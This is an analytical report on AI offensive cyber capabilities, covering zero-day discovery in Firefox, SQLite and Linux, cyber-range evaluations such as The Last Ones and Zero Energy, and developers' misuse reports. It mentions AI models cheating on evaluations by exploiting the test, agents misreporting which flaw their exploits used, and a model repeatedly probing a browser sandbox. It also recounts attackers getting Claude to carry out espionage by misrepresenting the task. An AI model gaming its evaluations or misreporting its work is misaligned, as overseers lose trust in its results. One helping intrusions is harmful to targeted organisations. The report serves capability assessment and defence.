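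The two companies drew different conclusions from this round of tests. OpenAI cited ExploitBench among its reasons for rating Astra Critical. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of the two cyber tiers in its own compliance framework because the company had "yet to see novel offensive capability". The ratings may reflect a real difference between the models, since Astra scored higher and OpenAI also had evidence from expert testing. But tests on known flaws can't determine whether a model belongs in either company's top level, which is reserved for models that find or devise something new.

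## Finding unknown vulnerabilities in real software

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a high share of the old Firefox flaws that Anthropic gave it. Anthropic suspected that some of them were in the model's training data, so it had the model search the current version of the browser for flaws that nobody had found yet, which the model couldn't have memorised.

In other ways, zero-days are weaker evidence than a benchmark. Suppose the tester at the library finds three flaws in the website in a week. Nobody knows whether the site has three flaws or three hundred, or how many a colleague would have found in the same week. Developers who announce zero-days leave similar gaps, because they spend what they like on the search and rarely say how many attempts found nothing. The strength of the evidence also depends on who besides the developer confirmed the flaws, and on how much of the work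 people did.

### One flaw in SQLite, then 112 reports to Mozilla

Google's vulnerability researchers and Google DeepMind turned the Naptime system into an AI agent called Big Sleep. In October 2024 it found an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding such a flaw in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before the faulty code had reached an official release.

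The team narrowed the agent's search by collecting recent changes to SQLite's code and removing the trivial ones by hand. It then asked the agent to look for related mistakes that might remain. The team thought this approach suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search.

The team also tried a fuzzer, a conventional tool that runs a program on many generated inputs, but it didn't find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time. Even so, they thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. They described one successful run and didn't say how many others had failed, so their result shows that a 2024 model could find such a flaw with help, but not how often.

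Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025. The model reported its first flaw after twenty minutes. Three Anthropic researchers checked that flaw before reporting it to Mozilla, which soon encouraged them to send all their findings in bulk without checking each one. Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports. Mozilla's staff had to sort these reports, some of which had nothing to do with security, to arrive at the total of 22.

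Anthropic also reported that Claude had found more than 500 zero-days in well-tested open-source software. That number is far larger, but it is Anthropic's own count, so Mozilla's ratings are better evidence.

### Mythos Preview and Firefox 150

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers on its own. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic said the model could find thousands of them. Anthropic then restricted access to the model because of these capabilities, although its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require it to.

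Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives detailed confirmation for one product. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found, of which Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla made 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Besides the 271, the April fixes covered 41 bugs reported by outsiders and 111 that Mozilla found itself, about a third each with Mythos Preview, other models and older methods.

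Mozilla rates bugs by the kind of crash they cause. It assumes that an attacker could exploit such a crash with enough effort, and generally doesn't build an exploit to check. A high rating therefore doesn't mean that anyone could have broken into Firefox with the bug. The 180 bugs were real and worth fixing, but in most cases an attacker would have to combine several flaws to get through the browser's layers of protection.

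Mozilla's engineers did a lot of the work. They had built a system that assigned the model particular files to search, required it to confirm suspected flaws with a test, discarded duplicates and sent the rest to people to fix. Over 100 people contributed code. Mozilla credited the jump in useful findings to better models and its own improved methods, but did not say how much each had contributed. It had developed the system using Opus 4.6, which had already found what Mozilla called an impressive number of unknown flaws.

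Mozilla also described some of the model's failures, which few others have done. Its logs recorded many attempts by the model to escape the browser's sandbox by a route that an earlier redesign had closed. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, doubted that future models would uncover entirely new forms of vulnerability. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but saw no new class of flaw among its findings, which fits his view.

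### Astra and the FrontierCyber tests

OpenAI rated Astra as Critical partly because of the model's attacks on a browser and an operating system that the company described as hardened. OpenAI reported that Astra found unknown flaws in both and built working exploits from them. The model escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it went from an ordinary user's account to full administrator control of the operating system.

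OpenAI did not name either product in its September announcement or cite confirmation from their makers. It called the assessments "expert-led", which could mean that the experts only chose the targets and checked the results, or that they suggested where to look. The first reading would fit the framework's phrase "without human intervention" much better.

Irregular provided outside evidence, although it worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. Its FrontierCyber suite gives models objectives to achieve on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Irregular plants no flaws and prepares no route to the objective, so a model may need a zero-day or may succeed with a known flaw in a realistic configuration. Irregular gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 226 challenges.

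| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

This test is much closer to a controlled comparison than a list of discoveries is, because both models faced the same targets and Irregular counted the failures. The difficulty labels are less reliable, because they are predictions and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones.

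The 86 solved challenges aren't 86 zero-days. Irregular reported "multiple" zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and described three in general terms because some systems might still have the flaws. One was in a widely deployed database system, another was in the browser that Irregular tested without its content sandbox, and the third let a phone app alter text messages it had permission only to read. Irregular was disclosing them to the makers.

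Irregular found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", while OpenAI reported success against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two companies may have tested different products, or OpenAI's experts may have given Astra more help or more time. Neither company defined "hardened", so they may also have meant different things by it.

### GPT-6 Cyber and the Linux kernel

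In November 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published the day before, describes the largest search for unknown vulnerabilities so far, in which the model examined part of the Linux kernel.

The search took place in mid-October. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), AI agents picked out about 7% of the Linux kernel's 40 million lines to examine. Other agents flagged 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours, and others reproduced 1,724 of them. The agents then wrote 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine with its standard protections on. Many of these relied on the same flaws, and OpenAI counted 948 distinct exploits. The run cost $1,213,430 in API credits.

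Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber*, a German news report, points out that these exploits are useful only to someone who can already run code on the machine. In the library, a reader who had broken into an ordinary staff account could use one to take over the whole computer, but a stranger on the internet would first need another way in. OpenAI, quoted in Enter.co's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report, nonetheless said that for the near future, defenders should assume that a well-resourced attacker with a basic account on an unpatched system effectively has full control of it.

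Many of the 948 flaws were not new. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, pointed out that people were publicly discussing a third of them. The Indian Express reported OpenAI's figure of 588 previously unknown flaws, or 62% of the total. By the end of OpenAI's ten-day analysis, kernel developers had patched 61 of the flaws and others were publicly discussing 299. Subtracting both from 948 leaves exactly 588, which is probably how OpenAI got the number. If so, it is only a rough count of zero-days, because some of the 360 excluded flaws may have become public during those ten days, and maintainers may have privately known about some of the 588.

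Agents search for the vulnerabilities, but OpenAI's security researchers review each exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers. OpenAI had promised this kind of review in June, when it launched a support programme for open-source projects in *Patch the Planet* (2026). ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical findings to maintainers by the time of the announcement, so the full count of 948 rested largely on OpenAI's own checks.

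Those checks were necessary because, in an early run, human reviewers found that 20 of the 200 successful exploits the agents claimed had used a different zero-day from the one assigned. Such mistakes would have distorted a count of distinct flaws. OpenAI then added an independent check that each exploit used the assigned zero-day.

The Firefox findings have better outside confirmation. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high-severity, and sent Mozilla evidence, tests and proposed patches. Mozilla had fixed more than 60 of them by the time of the German report. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), the Firefox engineer Brian Grinstead confirms that the model found high-severity flaws even after several generations of frontier models had helped harden the browser. The model also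 showed that 30 known Firefox bugs were worse than people had thought.

Dragos, an industrial security company, put one of OpenAI's models on a mock power plant network with almost no instructions. The model found two zero-days in engineering software for protective relays, the devices that trip a circuit breaker when they detect a fault.

### More flaws, or more searching?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it claimed a large improvement in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Exploit benchmarks support the claim about exploitation. Epoch AI had no good benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, so it examined public records from 21 notable organisations that had used the model through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's access programme for defenders. These organisations published 142% more high and critical vulnerabilities in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May.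 Because records lag behind discoveries, the true rise was probably larger.

Increased spending could explain much of the 262% rise. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the programme. If findings grow in proportion to the money spent on searching, spending 3.6 times as much would produce that rise with no improvement in the model. Many organisations had probably spent little on AI searches before, so their spending could plausibly have grown that much, but nobody has published what the 21 organisations spent.

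The records are also a poor measure of discovery because Epoch AI counted entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and a single entry can cover many bugs. Mozilla listed 316 internally found bugs in Firefox 150, including the 271 from Mythos Preview, under three entries. Opus 4.6's much smaller set of findings had accounted for 22 entries, so comparing the two models by entries would wrongly suggest that Opus 4.6 found more bugs.

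Google counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities across the industry in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* adds that Google saw a similar rise in vulnerabilities that attackers were exploiting. These figures suggest that something important changed in 2026, but like the narrower figures, they don't separate the effect of better models from the effect of more people using them.

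There is also good evidence that older models could find serious flaws. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how Heelan found a zero-day in the Linux kernel with OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, without giving it any tools. He was auditing that part of the kernel and had found other bugs there, so he knew where to point the model. Before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic had described frontier models as "world-class vulnerability researchers" based on Opus 4.6's work.

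AISLE, a security startup, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. But recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it, especially if someone has already picked out the relevant code. A model that flagged all code as flawed would pass the same test, though it would be useless in practice. To show that small models could have done the same job as Mythos Preview, AISLE would need to have them search whole programs, and then report how many false alarms they raised.

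The result from curl, a heavily audited code library, is harder to dismiss. Its developers had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was any better at finding issues than earlier tools. Epoch AI inferred that those tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found. That seems plausible, but there may also have been almost nothing left to find, in which case even a much better model would have done no better. The result is evidence against a large improvement over earlier tools, but it does not rule one out.

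Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, cited the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the two models were comparable, and added that a smaller, cheaper model could do as well if its user provided more scaffolding. Anthropic had expected rivals to need six to 18 months to catch up. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) was already questioning that estimate in early May. But the institute's published scores came mostly from contained puzzles and simulated networks, so they provide little evidence about which model would find more flaws in a browser.

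Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was that people could trust its findings more. Mozilla had tried GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the same purpose but gave up on using them at scale because of false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and rated severity more accurately, partly because it could write an exploit to prove that a flaw was real. Cloudflare, another partner, also praised the low number of false alarms. This is a substantial practical gain because maintainers have limited time and every false report uses some of it. However, having fewer false alarms doesn't show that the model detected many flaws that Opus 4.6 would have missed on the same budget.

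The case for a jump in discovery is stronger for OpenAI's later models, because OpenAI published the cost of two comparable searches. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 Linux exploits for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. GPT-6 Cyber produced 948 in October, using the same testing system, at about $1,280 each. OpenAI had spent 2.4 times as much, so at July's price it would have got about

166 × (1,213,430 / 513,690) ≈ 392

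exploits. Spending alone therefore accounts for fewer than half of the 948. It may account for less still, because later discoveries usually cost more once the easy ones are gone.

This comparison is also imperfect, because API prices aren't a reliable measure of how much computing a model used and the kernel had changed between July and October. The total combines finding flaws with exploiting them, so a model could score higher by exploiting more flaws without finding more. On a smaller test of websites, OpenAI measured recall, the share of the flaws present that a model found. GPT-6 Cyber reached 40.3% and Astra 32%, a real but much smaller gain.

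The evidence supports only part of Anthropic's claim, that Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in well-tested software and make them much easier for people to confirm. It does not establish that the model was a large improvement at finding them. Astra's results on FrontierCyber are better evidence of such an improvement, at least relative to GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have achieved some of its successes by exploiting known flaws more skilfully.

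## Intrusion into simulated networks

After finding a flaw in the library's website, the tester still has to get from the website to the fines server. Cyber ranges test that part. A range is a simulated network in which experts have arranged computers, services and vulnerabilities that an attacker must get through in sequence. In AISI's ranges, the attacker starts with initial access to the network.

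The model gets a goal and then works by itself, often for hours. It has to find out which computer holds the data it needs and which weaknesses are worth pursuing. It also has to keep track of which passwords it has collected and where they work, and notice when an approach has failed. AISI first adapted public capture-the-flag puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute switched to building its own ranges because the puzzles were unrealistic, too simple for advanced systems, and poor at representing defenders' monitoring.

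### Why results jump

If an attack has n steps, each step succeeds with probability r, and a single failure ends the attempt, the chance of completing the attack is r^n. For 32 steps,

0.95^32 ≈ 0.19 and 0.99^32 ≈ 0.72.

A model whose success rate per step rises from 95% to 99% looks only slightly better on a test of single steps, but it completes almost four times as many attacks. At 90% per step, it would complete about 3% of attacks. Testers might therefore see almost no successes on a range for several generations of models, and then see most attempts succeed within another one or two, even if the underlying skills improve steadily.

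Models in a range can usually retry a failed step, so persistence matters a great deal. If each try at a step works 80% of the time, a model with one try per step would complete fewer than one in a thousand 32-step attacks. With two tries per step it would complete about 27%, and with three about 77%. These figures assume that the model detects its failures, has enough tokens to go back, and doesn't repeat the same mistake on every try.

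Older models gained little from extra tokens. Epoch AI noted that GPT-4o stopped making progress on AISI's ranges well before it had used 10 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed.

### OpenAI's ranges and CyScenarioBench

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had two simulated networks in April 2025, neither of which o3 or o4-mini could complete unaided, and 15 by June 2026. The model is given an abstract objective, makes its own plan, and has to exploit and combine weaknesses that real networks are likely to have. OpenAI scores each network as passed or failed using pass@16, and its later system cards give a combined pass rate.

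As with pass@12 on the puzzles, a high combined rate shows that the model can complete such operations but gives little information about how often it does. A model that succeeded in one attempt out of ten on each range would, on average, pass about 81% of the ranges.

Irregular's CyScenarioBench uses pass@1 and counts a run as a success only if it reaches the final goal. Several developers report scores on it, and Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that these scores are comparable between companies.

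| Model | Developer | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 16.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% |

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes how the company's staff build scenarios from real incidents. They work out what the attackers had to decide and what constrained them, turn this into an attack tree (a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires), and build a new environment to match. Some environments include simulated employees who respond to attempts to deceive them, or recordings of meetings from which the model must extract a password. Unlike AISI's early ranges, they also include monitoring tools that respond to the attacker's actions.

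Irregular built the benchmark because models often did well on individual tasks but failed when they had to put them in order. They chose the wrong branch of the tree, made plans that led to dead ends, or lost track of how their actions had changed the network. The benchmark gives no credit for a run that fails at the last step, so a model that scores 0% may still do most steps well. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Mythos 5 probably exaggerates the difference in their skill at single tasks, but not in their usefulness to someone who wants a whole operation done.

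Irregular keeps the scenarios private, which prevents models from learning the answers in training but also prevents outsiders from judging how hard the scenarios are. The company acknowledges that simulated environments can't fully reproduce real defences or human behaviour, and that the benchmark doesn't yet properly cover several AI agents working together. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* mentions a recent case in which a swarm of agents sustained an intrusion for several days, which makes that omission more important.

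### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI tests models from different companies on the same ranges. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a network of about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts without any passwords and must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack's 32 steps form nine milestones, and the model has a standard set of security tools. When the record of the model's work grows too long, the scaffold condenses it so that the model can continue.

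In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. GPT-5.5 was the second to complete the range. It was first reported to have succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later gave the figure as 3 of 10 without explaining the change.

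Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per run. Its three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. If all 32 steps had been equally hard and each run had ended at its first failure, a model that completed 30% of its runs would have averaged about 12 steps in the others. This suggests that Mythos Preview mostly failed at a few difficult points later in the chain, although seven runs are weak evidence for that. If so, a small improvement at one of those points could have raised the completion rate sharply.

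Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial site. Mythos Preview couldn't complete it in the April test, but AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily show weakness with industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI then received a newer version of the model, the one Anthropic's partners used. This version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

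Success rates estimated from ten attempts are very uncertain, so the table below gives 95% intervals, calculated from the number of successes, assuming that attempts are independent.

| Range and model | Completed | Underlying success rates consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, first version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
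| Cooling Tower, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Any range that a model never completes in ten attempts | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |

A model that completes 3 of 10 attempts might have a long-run success rate of only 10%, or one above 50%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, chance would still produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The differences between GPT-5.5's two reported results, and between GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview, are no evidence of a difference in ability. A model might also be able to complete a network listed as "unsolved", since a model with a 10% success rate would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time.

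These counts do show that success is possible. Three complete runs of a 32-step attack can't be lucky guesses, as three correct quiz answers might be. The exact success rate may matter little to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

AISI concluded from the April results only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company networks by itself, once it had access. AISI's ranges had no defenders and few defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Repeated tries might help less in a defended network, where a second or third try at a step could get the attacker thrown out. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should include active defenders, since models may soon complete every range made up of passive, vulnerable machines.

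### Zero Energy

Like a capture-the-flag puzzle, The Last Ones has a route to the goal that its designers planted. For its next major test, a range called Zero Energy, AISI tried to build a well-protected network with no such route. It spent five months on the range with the American security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, found no complete path to the goal. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

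The cyber range described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separately administered Windows networks, for general business, management systems and research. The protections include single sign-on, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each machine that detects and blocks attacks. The model starts with a connection to the network but no passwords. The testers tell it only its goal, which is to gain administrative control of the research network.

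AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in mid-November, solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed attempts, and an unrelated fault in the test equipment cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, never solved it. With the same method as in the table above, 12 out of 12 is consistent with an underlying success rate as low as 74%, and 11 out of 11 with one as low as 72%. Both lower bounds are higher than any that the results on The Last Ones could establish.

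GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so the newer model was nearly three times as fast. Headlines reported GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The models' methods impressed AISI as much as their success rate. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and "built or repaired their own tools". None of AISI's earlier ranges had produced this behaviour. Zero Energy's designers knew the standard attacks, so a model limited to those would presumably have had much more difficulty with it.

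OpenAI's September summary matched the condition about unknown flaws in the company's definition of Critical. Zero Energy is closer to the alternative condition, a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers said the results supported the Critical rating for both models. The evidence that the models worked without human help and devised new techniques is strong, but whether Zero Energy was a hardened target is much more debatable.

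### What made Zero Energy easier than intended

AISI's designers meant the models to begin outside the company's protected systems. But the range's router was misconfigured, so the models could reach internal services from their starting machine without first taking over the outward-facing computers. AISI's review had missed the mistake. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the researchers as calling this "a position of assumed compromise", though the models still had no passwords.

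The results show what the models could do from inside the network, not that either could have broken in from outside. Starting inside is reasonable, since real attackers often get in by deceiving an employee. The Last Ones also assumes that the attacker already has access. AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and test both starting positions separately. A model may have done quite well to notice the mistake in the router's setup, but the claim that there was "no planted route" is less impressive if the designers accidentally left part of a route in place.

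The same problem can affect any range. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Some success counts may therefore include runs in which the model exploited the test itself, as o1-preview did on the broken puzzle.

Help Net Security lists several other conditions that favoured the models:

- AISI had disabled the safeguards that would normally make the models refuse. OpenAI responded, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, that the institute had tested a pre-release version, that the public model had stricter protections, and that wider access required extra vetting.
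- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, watched for intruders or responded to them.
- AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which helps keep stored passwords from an attacker who has already reached a machine. They didn't work well on simulated computers.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although AISI ran the GPT-6.2 Astra test in November.
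- The goal was narrow. The models had to obtain one administrator's password data, and didn't have to steal the research or disrupt the company.
- The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations depend on.

The lack of a security team is the most serious of these limits. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, said the results provide no evidence that a model could "evade a capable security operations team". Limited evidence from Irregular suggests that the models' ability to avoid detection barely improved while their other skills did. On Irregular's individual tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in both network attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% in evasion, where GPT-5.6 Sol had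 scored 51%. An alert team has a fair chance of stopping an intrusion that takes 15 hours, but much less of a chance if it starts on a Friday evening and nobody checks the alarms until Monday.

Other differences made Zero Energy harder to break into than many real networks. It had no old, forgotten machines, which are often the easiest way into an organisation. The NCSC thought it might be more secure than many live company networks, and Haigh considered it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves. He also said the test did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Both statements seem right, because the test was a good model of a careful small company with no one watching for intruders, and many companies are less careful.

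AISI described its results as a minimum. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person steering the model could improve them. The institute didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, though criminals might use them more often that way.

### How fast the length of tasks doubles

When AISI estimated the speed of progress in early 2026, it had only two ranges, too few to show a trend, so it used its shorter, self-contained tasks. Experts either completed each task while being timed or estimated how long it would take. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in expert time, that it completes at a chosen success rate. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

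In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. AISI published that figure in December, and Computer Weekly reported it in *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. By February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. At that rate the horizon would grow about 5.9 times a year, instead of about 2.8 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI said it was unclear whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

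Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research tested ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. METR's results for software tasks implied 4.2 months. These estimates use much the same method and probably many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent.

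The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. The tasks are a bigger weakness. Experts had timed just over a third of them, and only six took eight hours or more, the longest taking 12. Mythos Preview had saturated all six even with the token limit. AISI kept the limit partly because without it the models succeeded too often for the institute to calculate a horizon.

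A time horizon is also a poor guide to when a model will first complete a range. AISI thinks a human would need 20 hours for The Last Ones. At one doubling every 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to 20 hours would take about 29 months, but Mythos Preview completed the range about half a year after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. A prediction of the first success based on the trend would have been almost two years late. The two figures are compatible because the range allowed 40 times as many tokens and 3 successes in 10 is far below 80% reliability.

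In July 2026, AISI found that two recent models that anyone can download performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expected downloadable models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027. Users could remove such a model's safeguards, so anyone could then use a model with the abilities AISI measured with safeguards off.

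## Developers' reports of misuse by attackers

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed in a threat intelligence report that hackers had used Claude to break into several real organisations. No model completed AISI's simulated corporate network until five months later. OpenAI had been publishing similar reports on misuse of its own service since February 2024. For the first eighteen months, developers' conclusions about hacking hardly changed. Attackers were using models to do familiar work faster, and no company had seen a model give attackers a new capability.

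### How a company finds an attacker

Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes one way to find attackers' accounts. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 hacking groups, including 160 linked to governments. It collected signs of AI use from servers and other infrastructure it had already tied to known groups, and passed them to OpenAI, which looked for the matching accounts. This works well for established groups but would miss a new attacker whom nobody was tracking. Anthropic also uses automated systems to flag suspicious activity and a team to investigate it.

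The developer then tries to work out who is behind the account. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) connected a cluster of ChatGPT accounts to hacking groups that two security firms were following. In at least one case, someone had reportedly used the same email address to open an account and to send phishing messages, which is fairly good evidence of a link to a group. The evidence of a link to a government was weaker, since OpenAI said only that the activity looked consistent with what Chinese intelligence would want.

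Finally, the company bans the accounts, may warn victims and the authorities, and decides what to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents the most notable and novel cases the company had found and says that they "aren't typical misuse". OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) also presents a sample of cases.

A developer sees only part of an attack. If a criminal used a model to break into a library's computers, the developer could read the criminal's requests and whatever the attack tools sent back to the model. It might not see what the criminal later did with the readers' records, and it would need the library's help to confirm that the records were real.

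### Faster work on familiar tasks

The first joint investigation by OpenAI and Microsoft covered five groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups used OpenAI's models mostly to look up information, translate, fix code and draft phishing text. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond those of publicly available non-AI tools, and said this matched its expert testers' findings. Microsoft described the models as "another productivity tool" for attackers and had seen no significant attacks that used them.

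The match with the expert tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because the groups' activity depended on what they thought to ask for. Microsoft described much of it as exploratory, and in one case the model refused to help with malicious code. Two months later, the Illinois researchers' GPT-4 agent exploited most of the known flaws they tested it on, so the model could evidently do more than these five groups had used it to do.

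OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in October 2024. SC Media reported that hackers were still using ChatGPT only for tasks they could have done with search engines or other public tools. OpenAI had seen no "meaningful breakthroughs" in their ability to create new malware, according to TechTarget, and again said that this matched its assessment of GPT-4o, its model at the time. In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence group found government-backed hackers working more quickly with Gemini but saw no sign that they were developing novel capabilities.

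By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, including those used for scams and propaganda as well as hacking. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) said that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster", and the full report said the company had found "no evidence of new tactics". Anthropic had already detected the campaign it announced five weeks later. Both companies could be right, since each was describing its own customers.

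### GTG-1002

Anthropic had reported a more serious kind of misuse in August 2025. The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* (2025) lists five main cases from earlier that year. In the extortion case, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data and demand payment under threat of publishing it. Anthropic counted at least 17 targeted organisations. The model gave advice and carried out parts of the attacks, but a person still directed it closely.

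Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a campaign with much less human involvement. Anthropic detected it in mid-September, attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002, and spent ten days working out its extent. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

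The operators chose the targets and got Claude to cooperate by misrepresenting the purpose of the work. They also approved the main decisions, such as when to move from scouting to attacking and which data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and called the operation the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention.

Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but didn't publish the calculation. It gave two examples with timings. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. In these examples, people supplied between about 1% and 14% of the working time. That share doesn't measure how much the outcome depended on them, because five minutes spent rejecting a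 useless plan may matter more than five minutes spent on anything else.

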